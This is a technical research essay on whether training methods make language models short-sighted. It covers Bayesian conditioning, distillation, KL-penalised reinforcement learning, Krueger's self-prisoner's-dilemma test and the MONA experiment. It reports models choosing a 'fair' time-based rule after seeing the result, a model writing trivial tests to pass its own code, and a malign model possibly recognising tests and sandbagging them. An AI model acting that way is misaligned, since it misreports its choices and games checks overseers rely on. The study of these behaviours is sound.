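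The correlation between ratings and selection rates was 0.82 for GPT-5.5. This measures how consistently choices followed ratings, not how large the preference was, since small differences in selection rates can still track the ratings closely. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to a fraction of a second, and to 0.14 when it could use a tool that flipped a fair coin. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

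The time tool should have been enough for a fair choice, because a model could decide in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity and an odd one the second. But the models often looked up the time first and chose the rule afterwards. For example, Claude Opus 4.7, at a lower reasoning setting, had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it used an even-number rule that selected the climb. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that selected the climb.

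The model wrote a different rule depending on which activity the rule would select, so the later result seems to have affected the earlier text. A bad association with a label can't easily explain this. It is closer to steering than a shift in the probability of a single letter would be.

The models may still have been trying to pick what was best for the users. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of this and found that the models' own preferences usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out that explanation. They tested only tuned models, so the experiment can't show whether training on next-token prediction alone would produce the same behaviour.

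## A prompt that promises an inoffensive assistant

Murphy and Kinniment's two-option test assumes that a pure next-token predictor has no reason to favour the helpful option over the toxic one. This depends on the prompt. In a comment on their post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a prompt that introduces the text as a dialogue in which "the AI never says anything offensive". A base model that predicts well should then avoid the letter of the toxic option, because a dialogue in which the assistant picks that letter is less likely to fit the description. The model would show the shift that Murphy and Kinniment had looked for in tuned models, despite being trained only to predict the next token. Christiano wrote that this left him unsure what the experiment could identify, or what "non-myopic" meant.

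### Three models that avoid the same letter

Murphy replied that he would see no evidence of non-myopia in this case. He expected both myopic and non-myopic models to avoid offensive content after such a prompt, because of words they had already read. He thought a shift could begin to count as evidence only if the prompt left out the description and the shift was larger on prompts that made the model likely to repeat the option's text.

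Christiano then asked Murphy to compare three versions of the test. In the first, the model has the description in its prompt. In the second, developers use prompt distillation, which trains the model to give the same outputs without the prompt as it gave with it. In the third, they use reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each conversation that depends on whether the model said anything offensive. Christiano thought a competent model should avoid the offensive answer in all three cases.

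| Why the model avoids the offensive answer | Does Murphy expect a shift? | Murphy's label |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Yes | Myopic |
| Prompt distillation | Yes | Probably non-myopic, if the training uses completions of several tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably | More likely non-myopic than myopic |

Murphy based these labels on whether the prompt explicitly calls for inoffensive text and whether the training uses single tokens or longer completions. For reinforcement learning, he couldn't think of a plausible myopic algorithm that the training would likely produce and that would cause the shift, though he said he had spent only a few hours on the question.

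Christiano saw no such difference. In every case, the model avoids tokens that offensive text would naturally follow, so he thought one should call it myopic in all three cases or in none.

### Prediction given an outcome

A single formula describes all three models, exactly or approximately. Write $c$ for the text before the answer, leaving out the description, $t$ for a possible next token, and $G$ for the event that the dialogue turns out inoffensive. The probability that the next token is $t$ and the dialogue turns out inoffensive is $P(t \mid c)\,P(G \mid c, t)$. It is also $P(G \mid c)\,P(t \mid c, G)$. Setting the two equal gives

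$$P(t \mid c, G) = P(t \mid c)\;\frac{P(G \mid c, t)}{P(G \mid c)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. If the description is accurate, the left side is the correct next-token prediction for a text that includes the description. A token gains probability if the dialogue is more likely to turn out inoffensive after it, and loses probability if the dialogue is less likely to.

Suppose the letters A and B are equally likely without the description, and the assistant always repeats the option it picked. After A, the assistant repeats the obscenity but might censor it, so the dialogue has a 10% chance of turning out inoffensive. After B, it repeats the greeting but might add something rude, so the chance is 90%. Out of 1,000 such dialogues, 50 begin with A and turn out inoffensive, and 450 begin with B and turn out inoffensive. The correct probability of B given the description is therefore 450 out of 500,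 or 90%, and the log-odds difference is $\log 9$, or 2.20.

This shift lowers the loss on the letter itself. A model that ignored the description and gave each letter 50% would have an average loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gave B 90% would have an average loss of 0.33. The model does not accept a higher loss now for a lower loss later, so Murphy was right that the prompted model is myopic under the 2022 definition. The model does have to look ahead, because $P(G \mid c,t)$ depends on text that comes after the letter. But nothing in its training favours inoffensive dialogues. If the prompt described an assistant that does say something offensive, the same formula would give A 90%.

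Suppose instead that the assistant repeats the option one time in five, and that the dialogue is certain to be inoffensive if it doesn't. The chance of an inoffensive dialogue is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ after A and $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$ after B. The log-odds difference falls to $\log(0.98/0.82)$, or 0.18.

So the shift is about twelve times larger when the option's text is certain to follow its letter. A pure predictor with an outcome description in its prompt would therefore pass Murphy and Kinniment's repetition comparison. It would also pass their control tests, because two toxic options, or two helpful ones, would make an inoffensive dialogue about equally likely and so produce almost no shift.

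Murphy's remedy was to leave the description out. That removes the explicit version of the problem, but a base model can also infer an outcome from the rest of the text. Suppose 30% of the dialogues in the corpus with a certain opening come from websites that delete offensive ones. B is the answer in 90% of the dialogues from those websites and in 50% of the rest. A well-trained base model would then give B a probability of 62% after that opening, a log-odds difference of 0.49, even though the prompt never mentions offensiveness. The base models' results near zero in 2022 suggest that the prompts themselves didn't imply a good outcome.

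The formula also makes one explanation of Anthropic's coin-flip result more precise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored "heads" over "tails" by 88% to 1%. A predictor with no preference for good outcomes would match this, starting from a fair coin, if it predicted with high confidence that the outcome would suit the Assistant character and gave such an outcome 88 times the probability after heads as after tails.

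### What prompt distillation trains

Murphy took "prompt distillation" to mean the method that *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls context distillation. An ordinary prompt uses up some of the limited amount of text that a model can read at once, and processing it requires computation every time. Training the model on the prompt itself wouldn't have the same effect as prompting it, because the model would learn to predict text that resembles the prompt, not text that would follow it.

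Context distillation instead adjusts a model $p_\theta$, which doesn't see the prompt $C$, to match the original model $p_0$, which does. It lowers

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is the text that follows. The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over texts drawn from the first distribution, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same.

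Murphy couldn't determine whether this method trains on single tokens or on longer completions, and he said that his label depended on the answer. But the answer makes no difference to what the training rewards. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so for whole completions the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0(\cdot \mid C)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

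Each term compares the two models' predictions for one token. The text $x$ comes from the original model, so, as with the rare token "~!@", the new model's predictions can't change what it has to predict later. The loss is lowest when the new model gives every token the same probability that the original model gave it with the prompt.

A perfectly distilled model would therefore give B 90% in the example and have no incentive to accept a higher loss on one token to lower the loss on others. By the 2022 definition it is as myopic as the prompted model, contrary to Murphy's tentative label. The number of tokens doesn't matter unless the results of later text feed back into the choice of earlier tokens.

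This makes the two-option test harder to interpret. The distilled model shifts toward B although its prompt describes no outcome, and the shift is larger when repetition is certain. An experimenter who didn't know how the model was trained would see the pattern that Murphy proposed as evidence of non-myopia.

### Keeping only the good samples

Most of the InstructGPT models in the 2022 experiment learned partly from model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This kind of training also leads to the formula for prediction given an outcome. Let a base model write many texts, and keep each text $x$ with probability $P(G \mid x)$, where $G$ now means that it gets the top score. The texts that remain have the distribution

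$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,P(G \mid x)}{P(G)}.$$

Adding up the probabilities of all kept texts that continue $c$ with the token $t$ gives the earlier formula for $P(t \mid c, G)$. If the raters in the example give top scores to exactly the inoffensive texts, filtering 1,000 samples leaves 50 that begin with A and 450 that begin with B. A model that learns to predict the kept samples will give B a probability of 90%. If the assistant repeats the option one time in five, 410 samples with A and 490 with B remain, and the model will give B a probability of 54%.

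Every training step here is ordinary next-token prediction on a fixed text. The later text still affects what the model learns about the first letter, because the raters read each answer to the end before deciding whether to keep it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that filtering can produce the same distribution without any training. The software discards each unacceptable answer and has the model write another. If a developer wants an assistant that never curses, for example, the target distribution is $\pi_0(x)\,b(x)/Z$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $b(x)$ is 0 for texts with a curse and 1 for all others, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper prints the two values of $b$ the wrong way round.) In the running example, 90% of the answers that pass the filter begin with B, although the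 model still gives A and B equal probabilities. A system's output can therefore lean toward a later outcome even when the model inside it does not.

Repeated selection can shift the model's probabilities more than a single description would. If the developers sample from the newly trained model and filter again with the same acceptance chances, B's probability rises from 90% to about 99%, and the log-odds difference doubles to 4.39. This corresponds to predicting an answer that passed two independent inspections. A large shift in a tuned model may reflect many rounds of selection, so its size alone doesn't show that the training used reinforcement learning.

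### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In Christiano's example of reinforcement learning, the model writes whole conversations and gets a reward $r(x)$ for each. Korbak and colleagues explain that if training simply maximises the average reward, the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text or texts. They call this distribution collapse. As evidence that it happens in practice, they cite less fluent and less varied output in translation, summarisation and other tasks.

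Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the second equation for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the first equation makes the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

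$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is a constant, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model.

The result has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting point and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the probability of a good outcome. Korbak and colleagues use offensiveness as their example. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi^*$ is exactly the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

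Christiano's reward is simpler. Say it is 1 for an inoffensive conversation and 0 for an offensive one, and that the conversation's text settles which it is. The best next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(t \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_0(t \mid c)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,P(G \mid c, t)\big],$$

where $P(G \mid c,t)$ is the chance that the original model would finish the conversation without offence. This is a softened version of the formula for prediction given an outcome, because offensive conversations keep some weight. The table gives the log-odds difference in favour of B in the running example.

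| Model | Option always repeated | Option repeated one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.2$ | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| Prediction given an inoffensive outcome | 2.20 | 0.18 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the reward-trained model approaches the prompted one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update of the original model. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

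The penalty matters in principle, though. Without it, the model could get the full reward by picking A and then censoring the obscenity every time. With it, that strategy incurs a larger penalty than picking B, because the original model rarely censors the obscenity and training has to move the later text further from what the original model would have written.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what a next-token predictor has to compute to reach such an optimum. Let $q(s,y)$ be the score that the model gives to token $y$ after text $s$, before it converts its scores into probabilities. For a token that doesn't end the text, the ideal score is

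$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s,y')}.$$

Here $r(s,y)$ is any reward for the token itself, and $s \oplus y$ is the text with that token added. In training with a penalty, this reward includes the token's log probability under the original model. $V$ summarises the rewards of all possible continuations. In the running example, the two letters are equally good in themselves, but $V$ is lower after A because most of its continuations are offensive.

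Conversely, any next-token predictor's predictions are optimal for some reward under this kind of training. An ordinary base model, for instance, is optimal for a reward equal to the log probability of human text, as long as the training also rewards variety. One could therefore describe a model with no preference between outcomes as steering toward probable text. We can't infer anything about how developers trained a model from the fact that its outputs maximise some reward.

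This supports Christiano's argument that behaviour doesn't separate his three cases. It also suggests an answer to Murphy's search for a myopic algorithm. A reward-trained model could estimate how likely the conversation is to end well after each possible next token, and adjust that token's probability accordingly. The prompted and distilled models could use the same algorithm just to predict the next token correctly.

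In principle, distillation and reinforcement learning could produce two networks with identical parameters. The 2022 definition depends on what a model learned in order to lower its loss, so one of these networks could count as myopic and the other as non-myopic. The labels can usefully describe training, but no test of a finished network could determine which label applies. If "myopic" is meant to describe how a model works now, Christiano must be right that identical networks get the same label.

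But real networks may not be identical or optimal. Blondel and colleagues prove the exact equivalence for functions that can take any value for any text, and test it on tiny synthetic language models. For imperfect models, they bound the divergence from the ideal distribution by $2T$ times the largest error in any score, where $T$ is the maximum response length. With an error of 0.01 and a length of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20 nats, which guarantees very little. A distilled model and a reward-trained one could therefore behave quite differently on long texts, even if they had the same ideal solution.

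### When outside chance decides the result

The equivalence also assumes that the model writes everything that affects the outcome. Blondel and colleagues' setup has no outside events, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. In many real tasks, other people reply or chance affects the result, so predicting what happened before a good outcome can lead to different choices from maximising the average reward.

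Consider a game in which a player can take a sure 50 points or a gamble with a 5% chance of 100 points and otherwise nothing. In the records of past games, players choose each option half the time. If a prompt says that the player won 100 points, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid \text{won } 100) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

A predictor should be certain that this player gambled, but a model that maximises the average score should take the sure 50, since the gamble averages only 5.

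The predictor's answer is correct about a past game. It leads to a bad decision only if somebody uses it to choose a move in a game whose outcome is still undecided. The answer also depends heavily on how the prompt describes the result. If the prompt specifies only that the player won something, the probability that the player gambled falls to about 5%, because everyone who took the sure 50 won something.

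Reinforcement learning with a penalty also prefers the sure 50. For one choice followed by a chance event, it weights each option by the exponential of its *average* reward divided by $\beta$. The Bayesian version weights each option by the average of the *exponential*, which gives more influence to rare large wins:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\mathbb{E}[r \mid a]/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{Bayes}}(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid a\big].$$

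With the same starting model, $\beta = 10$ and the points as the reward in both cases, the first rule gives the gamble a probability of about 1%, and the second gives it 88%. If a model's own text determines the reward, the two rules give the same distribution over whole texts, because no chance event is left to average over.

In reinforcement learning, this difference is a known source of excessive risk-taking. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that an agent acting as though success were certain may take extreme risks for some chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artefact of exact inference, which makes the environment seem more favourable than it is. The usual correction is to let the agent infer its own actions from success while keeping the probabilities of outside events fixed.

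*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested the effect with Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past play. The model predicts a player's next action from the situation and the total reward the player went on to get. The user enters a high reward and takes the actions the model predicts.

One of their games has three actions, all equally common in the training records. One action always gives 1 point, while the other two are gambles that lose points on average. The first gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes gives exactly 1. Of the records that ended with 1 point, two-thirds came from the sure action and one-third from this gamble. A perfect predictor asked for a reward of 1 would therefore take this gamble a third of the time and average $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 = -0.17$ points. Even unlimited training data wouldn't help,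 because the prediction is already correct.

After training on 100,000 steps of random play, Decision Transformer scored −0.02 points on average at its best setting, while the sure action would have earned 1. It also fell short in a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. It won at most 57% of the time, compared with 81% for a corrected method. Twenty times as much data, up to 5 million steps, did not improve its play.

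The corrected method, ESPER, groups records so that a record's group doesn't depend on the player's luck. It then trains the predictor on each group's average reward instead of the reward from a single game. In the three-action game, this restored the full score of 1. Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect predictor, asking for an outcome reliably achieves it only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. This condition holds trivially when the model writes a text alone, but generally not in a conversation with a user.

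Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the problem to facts that are hidden from the model but known to the expert it learns from. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert always knows where the prize is and opens the right box. When the model has to choose without knowing, it picks each box half the time. But if it then treats its choice as the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should learn from the results of its actions but not treat the actions themselves as evidence about the world.

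They add that the same error affects models that act on a goal. The user chooses the goal, so that choice can't be evidence about hidden facts, but a predictor treats it as evidence. For example, if the prompt includes the statement that nobody took offence in a conversation, a predictive assistant may treat this as evidence that the user enjoys rude jokes. It might then tell one to a user who doesn't.

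### What a game of chance could separate

In a game like the one with the sure 50, a model whose prompt announces a win of 100 should gamble. So should a model distilled from that prompt, even without the announcement, and a model trained only on games that ended with 100 points. A model trained by reinforcement learning to raise its average score should take the sure 50. Of Christiano's three cases, distillation therefore belongs with prompting, whereas Murphy had tentatively grouped it with reinforcement learning.

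Training on top-rated answers could produce the same kind of gambling in ordinary language tasks, because an answer's rating depends partly on which rater happens to read it. Imagine a joke that one rater in five scores 7 and the others score 1, and a plain answer that everyone scores 6. If developers keep only answers with a 7, only the joke can be kept, although its average score is 2.2 and the plain answer's is 6. Reinforcement learning on the average score would favour the plain answer.

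The two-option test can't show this difference because its outcome is either good or bad. Even if chance partly decided whether a dialogue counted as offensive, a predictor conditioned on a good outcome and a maximiser of the average outcome would both favour the letter with the higher chance of success, differing only in how strongly they favoured it. An experiment needs at least three possible results to make them choose different options, so that the option with the best possible result can differ from the one with the best average.

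A cautious choice still wouldn't prove that a model had learned to maximise its average score. A pure predictor would also take the sure 50 if the prompt described a player with the highest average score, which is essentially what ESPER supplies, or if the text seemed to come from a careful player who plans ahead. A tuned model might gamble when its prompt announces a jackpot, because it can still use the announcement as evidence about the text. An experimenter would have to leave the announcement out to learn what the tuning itself rewarded.

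## A game against one's later self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test that needs no description of a good outcome, because the learner gets its goal only from rewards. They were concerned about systems that raise their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

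Developers may intend such a system to care only about the present click, but their training method may teach it something else. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit of activity that developers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training pushes a system to do well. The 2020 test checks whether the two are the same.

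### The payoffs

The test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in either row. But an agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. If the agent weighted the next step's reward by a fraction $\gamma$, cooperating would give the higher return whenever $\gamma$ was above one half. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, so a learner that works as intended should always defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

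The agent doesn't see its previous action, and in most of the experiments a single adjustable number sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues kept the game this simple so that a learner would almost certainly learn to cooperate if its training rewarded cooperation.

They also built a version for predictors. At each step, the predictor guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes its expected error at that step. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and lowers the error later. This is like the rare token "~!@" that leads to easy text, except that here the predictor's output changes what it has to predict next.

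### Why a basic learner defects

The basic learner in the game was REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. With $\gamma$ at zero, only the immediate reward counts, and REINFORCE agents almost never learned to cooperate. Ordinary gradient descent likewise passed the prediction version.

Carlsmith was unsure why policy gradients should behave this way. In his version of the game, an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that starts the day with a gift of 10 does much better than expected, and he wondered whether that result would strengthen the cooperative behaviour that led to the gift.

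The gift doesn't push the agent toward cooperating, as long as the agent makes each choice independently with the same probabilities. Suppose it cooperates half the time and averages 5.5 points. On a day with a gift, cooperating scores 4.5 above average and defecting 5.5 above. On a day without one, cooperating scores 5.5 below average and defecting 4.5 below. All four cases are equally likely, so the net push is toward defecting. The gift raises the score of whichever action the agent takes that day, so it gives cooperating no advantage.

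This argument fails if cooperating today is a sign that the agent cooperated yesterday. Two of the other methods that Krueger and colleagues tested use that correlation.

### Selection between learners

Population-based training runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. Krueger and colleagues judged performance by the reward at the last step of each interval. Each learner's own training still gave no weight to future reward, but many learners now cooperated. Cooperation was most common in large populations with short intervals. Population-based training also made predictors give up immediate accuracy to get targets that were easier to predict later.

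A learner that cooperates with a steady probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1).$$

A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 per step, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Defecting is better at any single step, but selection is between whole learners, and a learner that tends to cooperate has probably just benefited from its own earlier cooperation. Selection after every step can therefore still favour cooperation.

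An example in the paper's appendix starts with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector drops to −1/2, but the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace defectors with cooperators.

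Krueger and colleagues suspected that a second mechanism also contributed, because selection over intervals of several steps can reward an action for its later results. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

Developers do something similar on a small scale when they train several models and keep the best one. Carlsmith suggests that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. That is plausible when developers compare only a few finished models, but each comparison still favors whatever raised the final score, including earlier actions.

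### Q-learning with no weight on the future

Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings. In this test, the estimate was the average of the immediate rewards the agent had received for that action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate. No outer loop selected between learners.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while repeated defection earns −1/2. An occasional random defection after cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher than the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first,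 and the estimate falls again. The two estimates can stay close together while the agent cooperates on most steps.

The agents learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, they learned to defect. In the runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the cooperating agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. The cooperation continued after 50,000 steps, though the researchers haven't proved that it would last forever.

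The result also depended on the agent's starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that Q-learning with no weight on the future can fail the test, but not that it usually does.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Bell and colleagues that fits this pattern. The result concerns agents that learn the values of actions when the rewards depend on the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing actions. Such an agent can't settle on a policy if a different action looks better under that policy. It therefore can't settle on always cooperating here, because a single defection would earn half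 a point more.

### Moving learners between games

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They ran several copies of the game and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then gives up reward, and the benefit goes to the competitor that enters that copy next.

With population-based training, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learners in most settings. Cooperation stayed higher in small populations with very short intervals between selections, reaching as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating more than half the time.

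In a simulated news recommender, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning in recommenders that didn't use population-based training. Krueger and colleagues consider context swapping unsuitable here because the audiences in different copies of the simulation diverge, so a learner moved to a new copy faces a different task.

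### Telling a language model its goal

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), Krueger proposed applying the game to pre-trained language models. He thought pre-training should produce a consequence-blind model, but saw several ways it might not. Training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The model might follow functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were choosing for everything that runs the same decision procedure. Or it might imitate people who act for the future.

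Krueger and colleagues designed the game to test learning methods, which get their goal from rewards, but a finished language model has to get the goal in some other way.

An experimenter could describe the game in a prompt and ask for the highest score in the current round. Krueger expects that a model's failure to do this would be hard to interpret and might depend on the prompt. The model might cooperate because it misunderstood the rules or because it predicts that a person in the story would cooperate. Asking for the highest total score would be no better, because a model that cooperated would be following the instruction, much as a model avoids offence when its prompt promises an inoffensive assistant.

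*Coopshift* (2026) shows that such instructions can have unpredictable effects. The experiment gave models from seven lineages one decision in each of seven games. One prompt said that the current round was the last. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would reveal the model's action, and asked for the most points in the long run. The payoffs, the round number and the record of past play were the same in both. The second prompt raised cooperation in some combinations of game and model and lowered it in others. The prompts differed in three ways, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the effect.

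Krueger's other option is to fine-tune the model on many rounds of the game with short-sighted reinforcement learning, which trains each choice only on that round's reward. If the model kept cooperating, Krueger would consider this "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign" and would advise extreme precaution, such as not deploying the model until someone had investigated.

That conclusion seems too strong until the experimenter has ruled out more ordinary causes. In REINFORCE, the average push toward defecting is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating. For a model that starts out cooperating 99.9% of the time, the push is about 250 times weaker than for one that cooperates half the time. The model could keep cooperating for a long time just because it rarely tries defecting. To check for this, the experimenter could run a comparison game in which cooperating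 loses the same half-point but brings no later reward. If cooperation declines just as slowly there, the later reward probably isn't sustaining it in the original game. Because of the 2020 results, the experimenter should also avoid selecting between training runs by their final score.

A model that defects might not be harmless either. Krueger points out that a malign model might recognise the test, especially since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, and deliberately give the expected answer. He therefore suggests testing models during pre-training, before they can recognise the situation, and using more complex games. Such a test begins to resemble a honeypot, which gives a model a chance to misbehave to see whether it does.

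### The nearest experiment

No one appears to have published a run of Krueger's game on a language model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which compared short-sighted training with ordinary reinforcement learning in a two-step programming task. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Writing very simple tests therefore didn't lower the score at the first step, and it made the second step easier.

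In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also influenced how the model learned to write tests. It learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. In short-sighted training, only the reward for the tests influenced how the model wrote them. This model scored lower in training, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds for each method.

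This agrees with the 2020 result that learners trained only on immediate reward don't learn to help their later selves. It is weaker evidence about what a model has already learned from pre-training. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already tuned, and the researchers prompted it to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which they think affected what it explored. Writing trivial tests also didn't lower the reward at the first step, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model with an established "character" might pursue a multi-step strategy without any incentive from short-sighted training.

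### Imitating people who plan

A base model could cooperate in Krueger's game because it is predicting a person who plans ahead, just as it can write an ambitious minister's schemes and still be consequence-blind. A commenter on Krueger's post called this a central obstacle to testing language models and doubted that anyone could yet tell a model's own behaviour from its simulation of a character.

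Language models do write about the future when they play similar games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against other players and wrote reasons for their moves. Google's Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% of its reasons, and OpenAI's model in 76%. Yet OpenAI's model cooperated 91% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 84% when it didn't. In a tournament where games were likely to end sooner, it mentioned the horizon only 30% of the time and still almost always cooperated. So neither its cooperation nor its mentions of the horizon are good evidence that it chose moves for the sake of later rewards.

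The commenter suggested looking for behaviour that recurs across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. A model that imitates characters should cooperate often in a story about a careful saver and rarely in one about an impulsive gambler. If it cooperated more than such savers and gamblers do in each case, imitation would explain its behaviour less well. But in a tuned model, the recurring behaviour could come from the Assistant character, so the method is better suited to base models.

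A reply to the comment proposed testing models on material far from their training data, perhaps in a carefully chosen invented language. For example, the two actions could be "dax" and "blick", and the model could learn their effects from examples. This removes familiar words, but a capable model might still recognise the choice between spending and saving. The reply therefore also called for tests to confirm that the material is far enough from the training data. One such test could describe another familiar situation in the invented language, such as a chance to return a favour. If the model still behaves as people usually do, the invented language hasn't prevented imitation.

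Unfamiliar material also makes the game harder to understand. A model that defects may have failed to predict that cooperating increases later rewards. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can predict the next round's reward after each action.

Short-sighted fine-tuning addresses imitation more directly, because a model that imitates a careful saver earns half a point less each time it cooperates than it would by defecting. If the model cooperates only because it is imitating, enough training should teach it to defect.

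### Acting for the future while valuing only the present

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes two further reasons why a model might cooperate. They apply even to an agent that values nothing beyond its present reward. The post's button, which earns an agent 1 point now and loses it 10 in the next episode, leads to these rewards:

| Previous episode | Reward for pressing now | Reward for not pressing now |
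|---|---|---|
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Did not press | 1 | 0 |

An agent that takes the past as fixed will press, since pressing earns one more point in either row. If it presses every time, it gets −9 in every episode after the first, while an agent that never presses gets 0.

But an agent could also reason that its earlier self faced the same choice and thought about it the same way. If it presses, its earlier self probably pressed too, and it should expect −9. If it refrains, it should expect 0. The post calls this superrationality. The agent refrains for the sake of its present reward, although its later self also benefits.

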